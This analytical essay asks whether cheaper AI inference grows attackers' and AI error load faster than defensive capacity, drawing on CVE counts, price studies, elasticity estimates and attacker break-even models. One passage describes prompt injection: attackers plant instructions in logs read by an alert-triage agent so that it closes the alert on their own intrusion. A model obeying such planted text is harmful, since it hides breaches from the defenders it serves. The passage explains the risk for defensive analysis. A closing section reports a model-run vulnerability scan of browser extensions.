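# Does Falling Inference Cost Expand the Attack Surface Faster Than Defences?

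## What is growing, and what it is compared with

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines inference as the process in which an AI produces outputs from an input, applying what it learned in training. Training a large model is a huge one-off expense, whereas inference costs a little every time someone uses the model. For a task of fixed difficulty, that cost has been falling several-fold a year. As it falls, people give models work that used to cost too much to automate. A fraudster can send a different email to each of a million people. A software company can have a model check all of its old code for flaws, and a benefits office can get a summary of every file instead of only the difficult few.

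Defenders have to deal with the emails that get through, repair the flaws and catch the incorrect summaries. Cheaper inference also helps them do this work, since a model can sort suspicious emails or draft a repair. The falling cost therefore increases both defenders' workload and the amount of work they can do, and the dispute is over which grows faster.

### The vocabulary

AI companies price the use of their models in tokens, units of text about three-quarters of a word long. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, reading a 3,000-word contract (about 4,000 tokens) costs 0.4 cents. The cost per task is the number of tokens used times the price per token, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs ten cents and one in five succeeds, the cost per success is fifty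 cents.

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it plans, handles uncertain outcomes and works with little or no human oversight. An agent told that a website is down might read the server's logs, guess at a cause, change a setting and check whether the site has come back. Each step uses tokens, so the cost of running an agent depends heavily on their price.

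The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the usual reference for security terms, defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, affect the system or take data out. For a small firm, that means its web pages, its inboxes, the staff's phones and the login it once gave a contractor. NIST defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger. The definition covers weaknesses in procedures, such as a help desk resetting passwords for anyone who phones, and in software, such as a search box that treats whatever a visitor types as a command to the database. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* definitions describe an *exploit* as a tool that misuses such a weakness. For the search box, this could be a line of text that makes the database return every customer's address.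 A *patch* changes the code so that the search box treats what visitors type only as text. Publicly reported software flaws receive a number in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and most statistics on the subject are counts of CVE records.

### A comparison of growth rates

Three quantities rise as AI use gets cheaper. Misuse opportunities are harmful acts that are profitable, or become feasible, at current costs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) offers volume uplift as a measure of what attackers do with these opportunities. With AI, the number of attackers is multiplied by the attempts per attacker, and the result is divided by the same product without AI. If AI doubles the number of attackers and each makes five times as many attempts, the uplift is ten. Error exposure is the expected harm from honest mistakes,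 calculated as the number of decisions times the error rate times the harm per error. The monitoring burden is the machine and human work of watching AI activity and acting on what is found.

Against these stands defensive capacity: how much checking, blocking, repair and recovery defenders can do in a given time. Call the load x and the capacity c, and let them grow at steady rates g_x and g_c. Their ratio R then follows

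R(t) = R(0) · exp((g_x − g_c) t)

where R(0) is the ratio at the start and t is time in years. Below 1, defenders have slack. Above 1, work piles up.

Suppose a security team can handle 1,000 items a week and receives 500. The load doubles every year, so g_x is ln 2, or about 0.69. The team's capacity doubles every two years, so g_c is about 0.35.

| Year | Items arriving per week | Items the team can handle per week | R |
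|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,414 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 2,828 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2.00 |

For the first two years, the team grows fast and ends each week with no backlog. By the end of the fourth year, it has about 150,000 unhandled items, which would take about 38 weeks to clear even if nothing new arrived. More spare capacity at the start would only delay this. A team that began with ten times the capacity it needed would still fall behind after 6.6 years unless one of the growth rates changed.

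How much a given R matters depends on what happens to the items that wait. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models the chance that an attacker succeeds against the exposure AI adds to a firm as exposure divided by the sum of exposure and defence. That equals R/(1 + R), so the chance rises from one in three to two in three as R rises from 0.5 to 2. The formula is a convenient assumption and nobody has measured it, but its shape is sensible, rising steeply at first and flattening as exposure far exceeds defence.

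Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model the attack surface as a queue. New flaws join it, and each one leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. Attackers succeed more often when more flaws are open. In one of their illustrations, 100 flaws arrive per unit of time. Attackers exploit 84.16 of them when patching capacity is a tenth of the arrival rate, 6.79 when it equals the arrival rate, and 0.29 when it is twice the arrival rate. Most of the reduction comes from raising capacity to match arrivals, but doubling it from there prevents nearly all the remaining exploits.

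A defence that only keeps pace can hold R constant while the number of victims per year rises, as their second illustration shows. Five flaws arrive per unit of time, defenders can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. If AI then makes arrivals, attacks and patching four times as fast, R and the length of the queue stay the same, but exploits rise to 8.24. If only arrivals and attacks speed up, exploits reach 13.23. These exploit figures look low, because in a steady state every flaw that defenders do not patch must end in an exploit. That would give 2.5, 10 and 17.5, which leaves the ordering unchanged.

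Security scholars use the term "offence–defence balance" for the question of whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, concludes that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single answer. The balance can refer to what each side spends, the damage done, or how much inconvenience defence imposes. Cost estimates for offensive operations alone differ by six orders of magnitude. Nobody knows R(0) in the formula, so this section compares growth rates, which are easier to observe, at least in some areas.

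One such place is the CVE catalogue. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* data contain 11,556 records published from September to November 2025 and 49,146 from the same months of 2026. The count grew by a factor of 4.25, doubling in under six months, which is much faster than the load grows in the worked example. The weaknesses themselves may be older than their publication dates, though. Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, attributes most of the surge to AI working through long-neglected code in widely used products. On that account, the growth measures how quickly repair work is arriving and is weak evidence of whether software is getting worse.

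The growth also need not continue. Dontje expects the numbers to level off and decline once developers have worked through the old code and check new code with AI as they write it. This argument holds only if the stock of flaws is finite. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) proves that some attack always remains uncovered on an unlimited attack surface. Assuming constant growth rates is a way to state the question for the next few years, but it gives a poor forecast for the next twenty.

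### Surface and harm

A vulnerability can cause damage only if an attacker has a way to reach it and the ability to exploit it, as IEEE, the engineers' professional body, notes in its reference entry on the term. The attacker must also find the vulnerability, judge it worth using, exploit it, and get past any other obstacles.

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 openings. Attackers find 500 of them, consider 50 worth the trouble, try 40 and succeed with 10. If the number of openings doubles and the proportions stay the same, there will be 20 intrusions. But the proportions may change, because attackers who already have more targets than they have time for will gain little from another 1,000 openings. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that this was normal before capable AI, when vulnerable targets were never scarce and attacks were limited by skilled labour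 and the economics of exploit development.

If labour was the limit, cheap inference can also raise harm without adding any openings. Suppose there are still 1,000 openings, but models find all of them instead of half, and lower costs make a fifth of those found worth using instead of a tenth. If nothing else changes, intrusions rise from ten to forty.

So far, harm appears to be growing more slowly than the number of published flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that published flaws rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while flaws newly known to be exploited rose 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. Dontje reports annual growth of 105% in recorded flaws and 37% in exploited ones, and found that attackers had used only 3 of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release.

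There are reasons to be cautious about the falling share of recorded flaws that are exploited. Garrity warns that exploitation often comes months or years after publication, so the count of exploited flaws from 2026 is incomplete. The maintainers of Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, decline to divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, because the catalogue grew partly as a result of more organisations being allowed to issue CVE numbers. The number of exploited flaws is also still rising. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted an average of 10.5 newly exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026, a rise of 71%. By Garrity's count, the exploited share fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026. It was still about 1.4% in mid-November,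 when the year's total had already passed 100,000, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). If the share has stopped falling, exploited flaws are now increasing at the same rate as recorded ones.

The same gap between surface and harm exists for mistakes. A wrong summary does no harm in a file that nobody opens, but it can leave a family unable to pay its rent if a caseworker relies on it to stop a payment.

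### Which costs fall

Cheaper inference lowers the cost of some parts of a job but not others. Scanning a network, drafting a message and classifying a document are now mostly computation, but deciding whether to shut down a hospital's records system during a suspected break-in is not.

According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), AI can shorten more of the attacker's work than the defender's. It speeds up reconnaissance, the search for vulnerabilities, and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The defender's work of monitoring systems, confirming alerts, coordinating a response and installing patches is harder to shorten, because it involves several teams and a careless step can break a working system.

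In a hypothetical example, an attack costs $10, of which $9 is computation. Handling the resulting alert also costs $10, of which $1 is computation and $9 is an analyst's time. If inference becomes ten times cheaper for both sides, the attack costs $1.90 and handling the alert costs $9.10. The same price drop therefore cuts the attacker's costs by 81% and the defender's by 9%.

Patching is the clearest case on the defender's side. A model may write a repair in minutes, but someone has to test it against the other software that depends on the old behaviour, and then every customer has to install it, which many do slowly. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release, and lower token prices will not raise that share.

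Attackers also have costs that cheaper inference does little to reduce. The $10 example keeps these small, which favours the attacker. A thief who empties an account must move the money where the bank cannot recover it. That usually takes accomplices, who must be paid and sometimes talk to the police. Murphy and Stone give the threat of arrest as one reason there have been fewer attacks than a pure profit calculation would predict. Cheaper break-ins matter less where moving the money was always the hard part.

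The line between the two sorts of cost moves as models take over work from people. Models already do some of the testing that engineers used to do by hand, and they will do more. Work that needs someone else's cooperation, or someone to answer for the outcome, seems likely to stay expensive longest. When a process includes such work, it limits the speed of the whole process. If a company finds flaws twenty times faster but installs patches at the old speed, its capacity for the purposes of R is unchanged.

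### Three cases

Banks have long scored card payments for fraud with small statistical models. Cheap inference lets a bank put every payment through a much larger model that can also read the customer's messages and recent history. If the bank handles ten million payments a day and the model wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff would have 10,000 false alarms to resolve each day. At ten minutes each, that would take about 208 people working eight-hour shifts, and the bank would still have to pay them even if the scoring were free.

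The second case is an office, such as a court, a clinic or a benefits agency, that summarises every file. Staff used to summarise the 2,000 hardest files a year and made a serious mistake in 4% of them, or 80 files. A model now summarises all 100,000 files and makes serious mistakes at half that rate, which is 2% or 2,000 files. Whether the office is worse off depends on how much harm each mistake does, which may well be less in the easy files, and on what used to happen to the 98,000 people whose files nobody had time to read properly.

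The third comes from security teams. A security alert is an automatic notice that something on a network looks odd, and large organisations get far more of them than their analysts can read. An agent can review every alert, pull the relevant logs, and either close the alert or pass it to a person. This adds directly to defensive capacity, but it also adds to what must be defended. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* counts each new agent and each connection it uses as a potential entry point, and this agent reads logs and emails that attackers may have written. Attackers can plant instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection, and if the agent has the authority to close alerts, they could get it to close the alert about their own break-in.

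## How fast tasks get cheaper, and how many more are run

A low price per token does not guarantee a low cost per task, because models differ in how many tokens they use. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too, so two models with the same token prices can cost very different amounts for the same task.

In October 2026, three leading models each scored 53 on the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares models. Willison (2026), a programmer's log of model prices, lists each model's price per million tokens of input and output, and the cost of running the firm's tests on it.

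| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $13,129 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $5,324 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $2 | $10 | $2,407 |

Fable and Astra cost the same per token, but the tests cost two and a half times as much with Fable. Astra cost five times as much as Argon per token, but only 2.2 times as much for the tests. The cost of a task also varies within a single model, because users can choose how long it reasons. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 12 cents at the "high" reasoning setting and 89 cents at the maximum.

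A useful measure of falling prices holds the quality of the work fixed. It tracks the cost of reaching a chosen score on a chosen test with the cheapest model that can do so at each date, multiplying the tokens used by their price. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach a score of roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. Although each token cost nearly three times as much, the total bill fell by about two-thirds in eight months.

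### Five to ten times cheaper a year

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, applied this method to the largest set of test costs they know of. They took the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's pages, and multiplied them by the tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's test runs. The tests were GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software). For each test they fitted the equation

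log(cost of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error

where t is time in years. The logit of a score Y is ln(Y/(1 − Y)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a given score. On GPQA-Diamond it was about −1.67, so the cost of a given score shrank each year to e^(−1.67), or 19%, of what it had been. That is a 5.3-fold fall.

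The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price.

| Test | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a five- to tenfold fall in price each year. Prices fall faster for buyers who shop around, which a fraudster probably does more than a hospital with a three-year contract. The software figure is the least certain. It rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes both no change and a price rise. Unfortunately, software repair is also the test most similar to finding and fixing security flaws.

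The cost also falls faster at higher scores. It fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. A task that only the best models can do gets cheap quickly, while one that small models have done for years has less room to get cheaper.

To find the cause, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of computing. Prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves a roughly threefold yearly fall from better algorithms, including everything from training data to model design. On AIME, prices fell about 2.5 times as fast when the sample included closed models, which may be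 because competition reduced profit margins. Algorithms can keep improving after margins have shrunk as far as they can.

Epoch AI had earlier published much larger numbers. On six tests, it tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match an older model's score. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and in December 2024 a small Microsoft model, Phi 4, scored higher for $0.12.

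Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. Epoch AI compared prices per token, which misses the extra tokens that reasoning models use. It included the market's first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and it had far fewer models for each test. The timing argument looks weak to me, because Epoch AI found its fastest falls in the last year of its data, and the later study also covers much of that year. The use of token prices is the more convincing explanation. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, also used token prices, and found that GPT-4's level of ability became a thousand times cheaper in two years, or a factor of about 32 per year.

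By February 2026, Epoch AI had settled on an estimate that the cost of a task falls "very roughly" five to ten times a year. It called its older analysis poor evidence for the rate, because that analysis ignored reasoning models and was probably vulnerable to models having seen the test questions in training. Some of the problem with test scores remains in the newer estimates, because developers make cheap models partly by training them to imitate expensive ones, and such models tend to do better on tests than their general ability would warrant. The cost of messy real work may therefore fall more slowly.

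Although reaching a given score gets cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model of the day rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it. The new top score then costs ten times what the old one did, while the old score now costs a tenth of what it did.

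### The price of an agent's hour

Agents do longer jobs than answering test questions, and people disagree about whether their costs are rising. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes in half of its attempts. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord divided the cost of a task at an agent's horizon by the length of the horizon to get an hourly rate that can be compared with a wage. If an agent spends $30 on a task that takes a person two hours, it costs $15 an hour.

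Ord used a METR chart of how each agent's horizon lengthens as its budget grows. Every curve eventually flattens, so each agent has a budget at which an hour of work is cheapest. At that budget, an hour cost from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Longer tasks cost far more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expected practical use to fall further behind the capabilities in METR's headline results.

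Ord acknowledged that the chart covered few models. He also noted that METR seemed to have estimated the cost of OpenAI's models from an older one, o1, which could make them look several times more expensive than they were.

Dividing the budget by the horizon can also overstate the cost per hour. The budget on METR's chart is the most an agent may spend on any one task. Raising it lengthens the horizon partly because the agent can finish some tasks much longer than the horizon, and those tasks use most of the money. Suppose an agent needs a budget of $40 to finish some four-hour tasks, and these successes raise its horizon to an hour and a half. Dividing $40 by 1.5 gives about $27 an hour, although the four-hour tasks cost $10 an hour and the shorter ones may have cost much less.

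METR's records of individual runs fit this objection. When GPT-5 succeeded at tasks of one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29. For recent leading models, successful runs near the horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, and that share has not risen from model to model. Successful runs may be cheaper than failed ones, and counting failures raises the share, especially for OpenAI's early reasoning models. Still, the individual runs are better evidence than rates read off a chart, and they give little support to the idea that agents are becoming too expensive to use.

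Epoch AI replied to Ord with a different argument. All the agents in the comparison were among the best available when they came out, so the chart doesn't show how the cost of a task changes afterwards. If a job costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold yearly fall brings that to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI adds that the fall may slow, since models below some size are probably too small to work well as agents.

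At the rates above, a job that costs $50,000 at first will cost $50 in three to four years. Until then, only a few well-funded groups can afford to run it often, and defenders can see which jobs will soon be cheap.

### Price lists and actual spending in 2026

Prices moved in both directions in 2026. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions growing pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. By November, according to Willison, Luna's successor, GPT-6 Luna, cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, and Anthropic and Meta were selling small models at the same rates. The input price of OpenAI's cheapest model had fallen about tenfold in four months.

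At the top of the market, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus 5. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the AI market, notes that the output price of Google's flagship had risen from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. By mid-November, the newest versions of Fable and of OpenAI's Astra were down to $8 and $40, still 80 times the price of the small models. Google had also announced that two of its Gemini 4 models would double in price on 1 December.

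*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found a similar split in 62 price records from 2020 to 2026. The price of economy models halved every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices showed no clear trend. These fits are rough (time explains only 19% of the variation in economy prices) and don't adjust for quality.

The recent fall at the cheap end looks steeper when quality is held fixed. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) puts Luna's cost per task at about 6% of what comparable performance cost a year earlier, a 17-fold fall. This figure comes from the model's seller, and it is above the five-to-tenfold range but below the 31-fold fall that Gundlach and colleagues found for the highest scores.

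As models got cheaper, buyers moved to better ones at about the same price per token. Demirer and colleagues weighted prices by the tokens customers bought through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hundreds of models. They found that customers paid about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens throughout 2025. Over the same months, the median score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on Artificial Analysis's index, which then ran from 0 to 1.

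Tunguz reports in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2026 went to models below the state of the art. The six that carried most of the traffic delivered about 77% of the leading models' performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price.

### From price to volume

An organisation has reason to give a task to a model when the result is worth more than it costs. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* describes cheaper tokens as bringing more work across this "participation threshold". The size of the increase depends on how many tasks were previously worth slightly less than they cost.

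Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims a month for which an automatic check is worth more than a dollar, and 6,300 for which it is worth more than ten cents. When the cost of a check falls from a dollar to ten cents, the insurer goes from 1,000 checks to 6,300. Economists describe this response by its elasticity, the percentage rise in volume for each 1% fall in price when the changes are small. For large changes at a constant elasticity,

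volume growth = (price-fall factor)^elasticity

The insurer's elasticity is 0.8, since 10^0.8 is 6.3.

| Elasticity | Volume after a fivefold price fall | Volume after a tenfold price fall | Spending after a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 0.16 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 0.8 | 3.6 times | 6.3 times | 0.63 times |
| 1.1 | 5.9 times | 12.6 times | 1.26 times |

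When the price falls, the people who have to check the results face more work at any elasticity above zero. Much of the writing on this subject is about whether the elasticity is above 1, in which case total spending rises as the price falls, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. That threshold matters to anyone forecasting electricity use or OpenAI's revenue, but it has no special importance for the people checking results.

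Comparing growth rates gives a more relevant threshold. If the load grows in proportion to the number of tasks, its yearly growth rate is the elasticity times the natural logarithm of the price-fall factor. The security team's capacity in the earlier example grew at a rate of 0.35. If prices fall fivefold a year, the load outgrows the team at any elasticity above 0.22. If they fall tenfold, the threshold is 0.15.

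### How buyers respond to price

The best published estimate of how use responds to price comes from Demirer and colleagues. Good models are both expensive and popular, so simply comparing price and use makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. To avoid this, the researchers took open-weight models that several companies sell and compared daily use as those companies' prices diverged. They found an elasticity of 1.11, compared with 0.55 without any adjustment for differences between models.

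Demirer and colleagues expect the short-run elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller than 1.11, because a company that cuts its price takes customers from others selling the same model, which adds nothing to total demand. They say the effect could be larger over several years, because firms take time to decide what to use AI for.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that use responded much less to price on the same marketplace. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. This estimate compares different models, so it probably has the problem that Demirer and colleagues tried to remove.

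A price promotion in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenRouter halved the prices of two OpenAI models, Luna and the mid-range Terra, from 27 July to 14 August, on top of OpenAI's own cuts on 30 July. For most of that time, Luna was 90% cheaper than before and Terra 60% cheaper. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, a sister model with no discount. Taken at face value, these figures imply price elasticities of 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra.

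These figures mostly measure customers switching between models. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. About three-quarters of that gain came from other companies' models, and some of the rest came from other OpenAI models. All three models were less than three weeks old when the promotion began, so use might have grown anyway. The episode does show how fast customers can move a large volume of work to a cheaper model.

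The plausible elasticities therefore run from about 0.06 to 1.1. With prices falling by a factor of five to ten each year, the number of tasks run could grow by as little as 10% a year or as much as thirteenfold. I would guess that the true elasticity over several years is well inside this range and above the 0.22 threshold, but no one has measured it.

### Tokens and tasks

Total use has grown. a16z's *The State of AI* reports that OpenRouter's traffic grew from roughly 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion by late 2025. The average price paid per token hardly changed during 2025, so cheaper tokens cannot directly explain much of that year's growth. Better models, new customers and the spread of agents are more likely causes. OpenRouter is also a young company, and part of its growth may be usage that previously went directly to AI companies.

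Token counts are a poor guide to the number of tasks because agents use far more tokens per task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that a programming task given to an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single question that required reasoning about code. If a platform handles 1,000 code chats a day and ten of them become agent tasks, its token use rises to about 13 times the original level while the number of tasks stays at 1,000.

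The extra tokens can add to the monitoring burden, because an agent reads files, runs commands and changes settings as it works, and any of those steps may need checking. A count of actions would measure this burden better than a count of tokens or tasks, but OpenRouter and the AI companies do not publish one.

### The bank, the office and the security team

The table shows what full coverage would cost in the three running cases at late-2026 prices. It assumes that a file takes 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a card payment takes 2,000 and 50, and a security alert takes 200,000 and 5,000 because the agent has to read through logs. The small model is GPT-6 Luna and the flagship is GPT-6.2 Astra.

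| Work | Volume | Small model | Flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising files | 100,000 a year | $250 a year | $20,000 a year |
| Scoring card payments | 10 million a day | $2,250 a day | $180,000 a day |
| Reviewing security alerts | 10,000 a day | $225 a day | $18,000 a day |

At the small model's prices, the cost of computation is no longer a reason to leave any file unsummarised. Paying people $30 an hour to spend ten minutes checking each summary would cost $500,000 a year, far more than the computation. At the same wage, the bank's 208 reviewers of false alarms would cost about $50,000 a day, or 22 times as much as the scoring.

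These cases also show where the constant-elasticity formula stops working. A bank that handles ten million payments a day has only ten million to score. Once it scores them all, it can use a further fall in price only to run a better model or analyse each payment for longer. That may reduce its error rate, but it doesn't increase the number of decisions. For work of this kind, volume rises in a single jump when full coverage becomes affordable.

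It is less clear how many organisations have begun running such tasks broadly. When OpenAI cut Luna's price, it said that large-scale document analysis and the sorting of customer interactions "can become economical to run broadly", but it did not say how many customers were already doing so.

### What holds volume back

The cost that matters to an organisation includes everything needed to make the output usable. When most of that cost is staff time, as with the security alert discussed earlier, a tenfold fall in the price of inference may cut the total by only 9%. At an elasticity of 0.8, the number of tasks run would then rise by 8%, compared with a 6.3-fold rise if inference were the whole cost.

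For some tasks, the largest cost is the expected liability for mistakes. *The Headless Firm* (2026) counts this liability as part of the cost of each action an agent takes. When the agent signs a contract, settles a payment or files a document with a regulator, the liability is orders of magnitude larger than the computing bill, and cheaper chips do not reduce it. A firm may therefore let a model draft a thousand contracts but still have a lawyer sign each one.

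*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) lists reasons why organisations might not run more automatic evaluations as the price falls. They may have little unmet need, or the extra evaluations may be worth little. Integration and review may cost more than inference. Legal or professional rules may limit automation, and managers may not trust the evaluator. If a doctor must read every scan, a clinic can add a model's opinion but cannot process more scans than its doctors have time to read.

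Many buyers who could use cheaper models have also not chosen them. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Buyers may doubt the scores, worry about privacy or want technical support. Finished products built on the models are also still "in their infancy" outside a few industries, according to the 2026 version of the same study, as quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*.

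Most of these limits apply to organisations that answer to customers, courts and regulators. A fraudster who sends a million emails needs no approval from a compliance department and faces few consequences when a message goes to the wrong person. For the same fall in price, attackers could therefore increase the number of tasks they run faster than the organisations they target do, at least where computation was the attackers' main expense.

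## When an attack pays

A criminal who is after money gains from an attack if the chance of success times the proceeds exceeds everything the attempt costs:

p · G > I + L + F + E

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and G is what the attacker takes if it does. The costs are inference (I), labour (L), infrastructure such as servers and accounts (F), and expected punishment (E), which is the chance of getting caught times the penalty.

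Suppose an attack on a small business succeeds once in 100 attempts. Each attempt costs $24: $15 for inference, $4 for labour, $2 for infrastructure and $3 in expected punishment. A success then has to bring in at least $2,400 for the attacker to break even.

| Price of inference | Cost of an attempt | Smallest proceeds that pay |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $24.00 | $2,400 |
| 5 times lower | $12.00 | $1,200 |
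| 25 times lower | $9.60 | $960 |
| Free | $9.00 | $900 |

The first fivefold fall in token prices halves the proceeds an attacker needs, so businesses with $1,200 to lose become worth attacking. The next fivefold fall lowers the threshold by only a fifth. A business with less than $900 to lose stays unprofitable to attack however cheap tokens get, unless models also take over some of the labour or succeed more often.

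### Why most possible attacks never happen

Most internet users ignore much of the security advice they get and still come to no harm in a typical year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, attribute this to the attacker's need to profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

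Cheap inference lowers part of the attacker's cost. Paying someone $6 an hour to spend ten minutes on each of a million names would cost $1 million. A small model that reads 5,000 tokens about each person, at $0.10 per million tokens, would cost $500 in total. The attacker would still have to obtain the text, get past the bank's other checks and move the money.

Finding people worth attacking is expensive too. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* treats this as a problem of detecting rare cases. If one person in 10,000 would yield a profit, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. If each attempt costs a fifth as much, one success in 100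 is enough, and the sign has to be only 100 times as common. A sign that strong is still hard to find, so many profitable targets remain difficult to identify.

"Money mules", the accomplices who move stolen money out of the bank's reach, are also in short supply. According to Herley, a mule can make one or two transfers before payments start to bounce, and the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. A gang with 20 mules a month, each making two transfers of $2,000, can take $80,000 a month whether it has a hundred passwords or a hundred thousand. This is why stolen passwords sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

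Much of this evidence dates from around 2010, when a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Cashing out has become easier for some crimes since then. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) give Bitcoin as an example of a technology that changed the economics of malware by helping criminals move money.

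### Small targets and personal messages

Attackers have usually had to choose between spending weeks of skilled work on one bank and using the same crude attack on millions of people. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could let them do both. For attacks on software, they use a simple version of the break-even condition, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit.

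Criminals have mostly left obscure software alone because attacking it rarely pays. Suppose an attacker makes ten cents per user. A flaw in a program with ten million users is worth $1 million, which easily covers $50,000 of expert work. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users is worth $1,000. The obscure program is probably easier to break into, but not a thousand times easier, and if the work costs $2,000, the attacker loses money. If a model can do the same work for $100, the attacker makes $900.

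Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for flaws in 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The scan cost $270, or $1.35 per extension. The model reported 54 extensions as vulnerable. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19 flaws, three of them serious, so each serious flaw cost $90 in inference to find.

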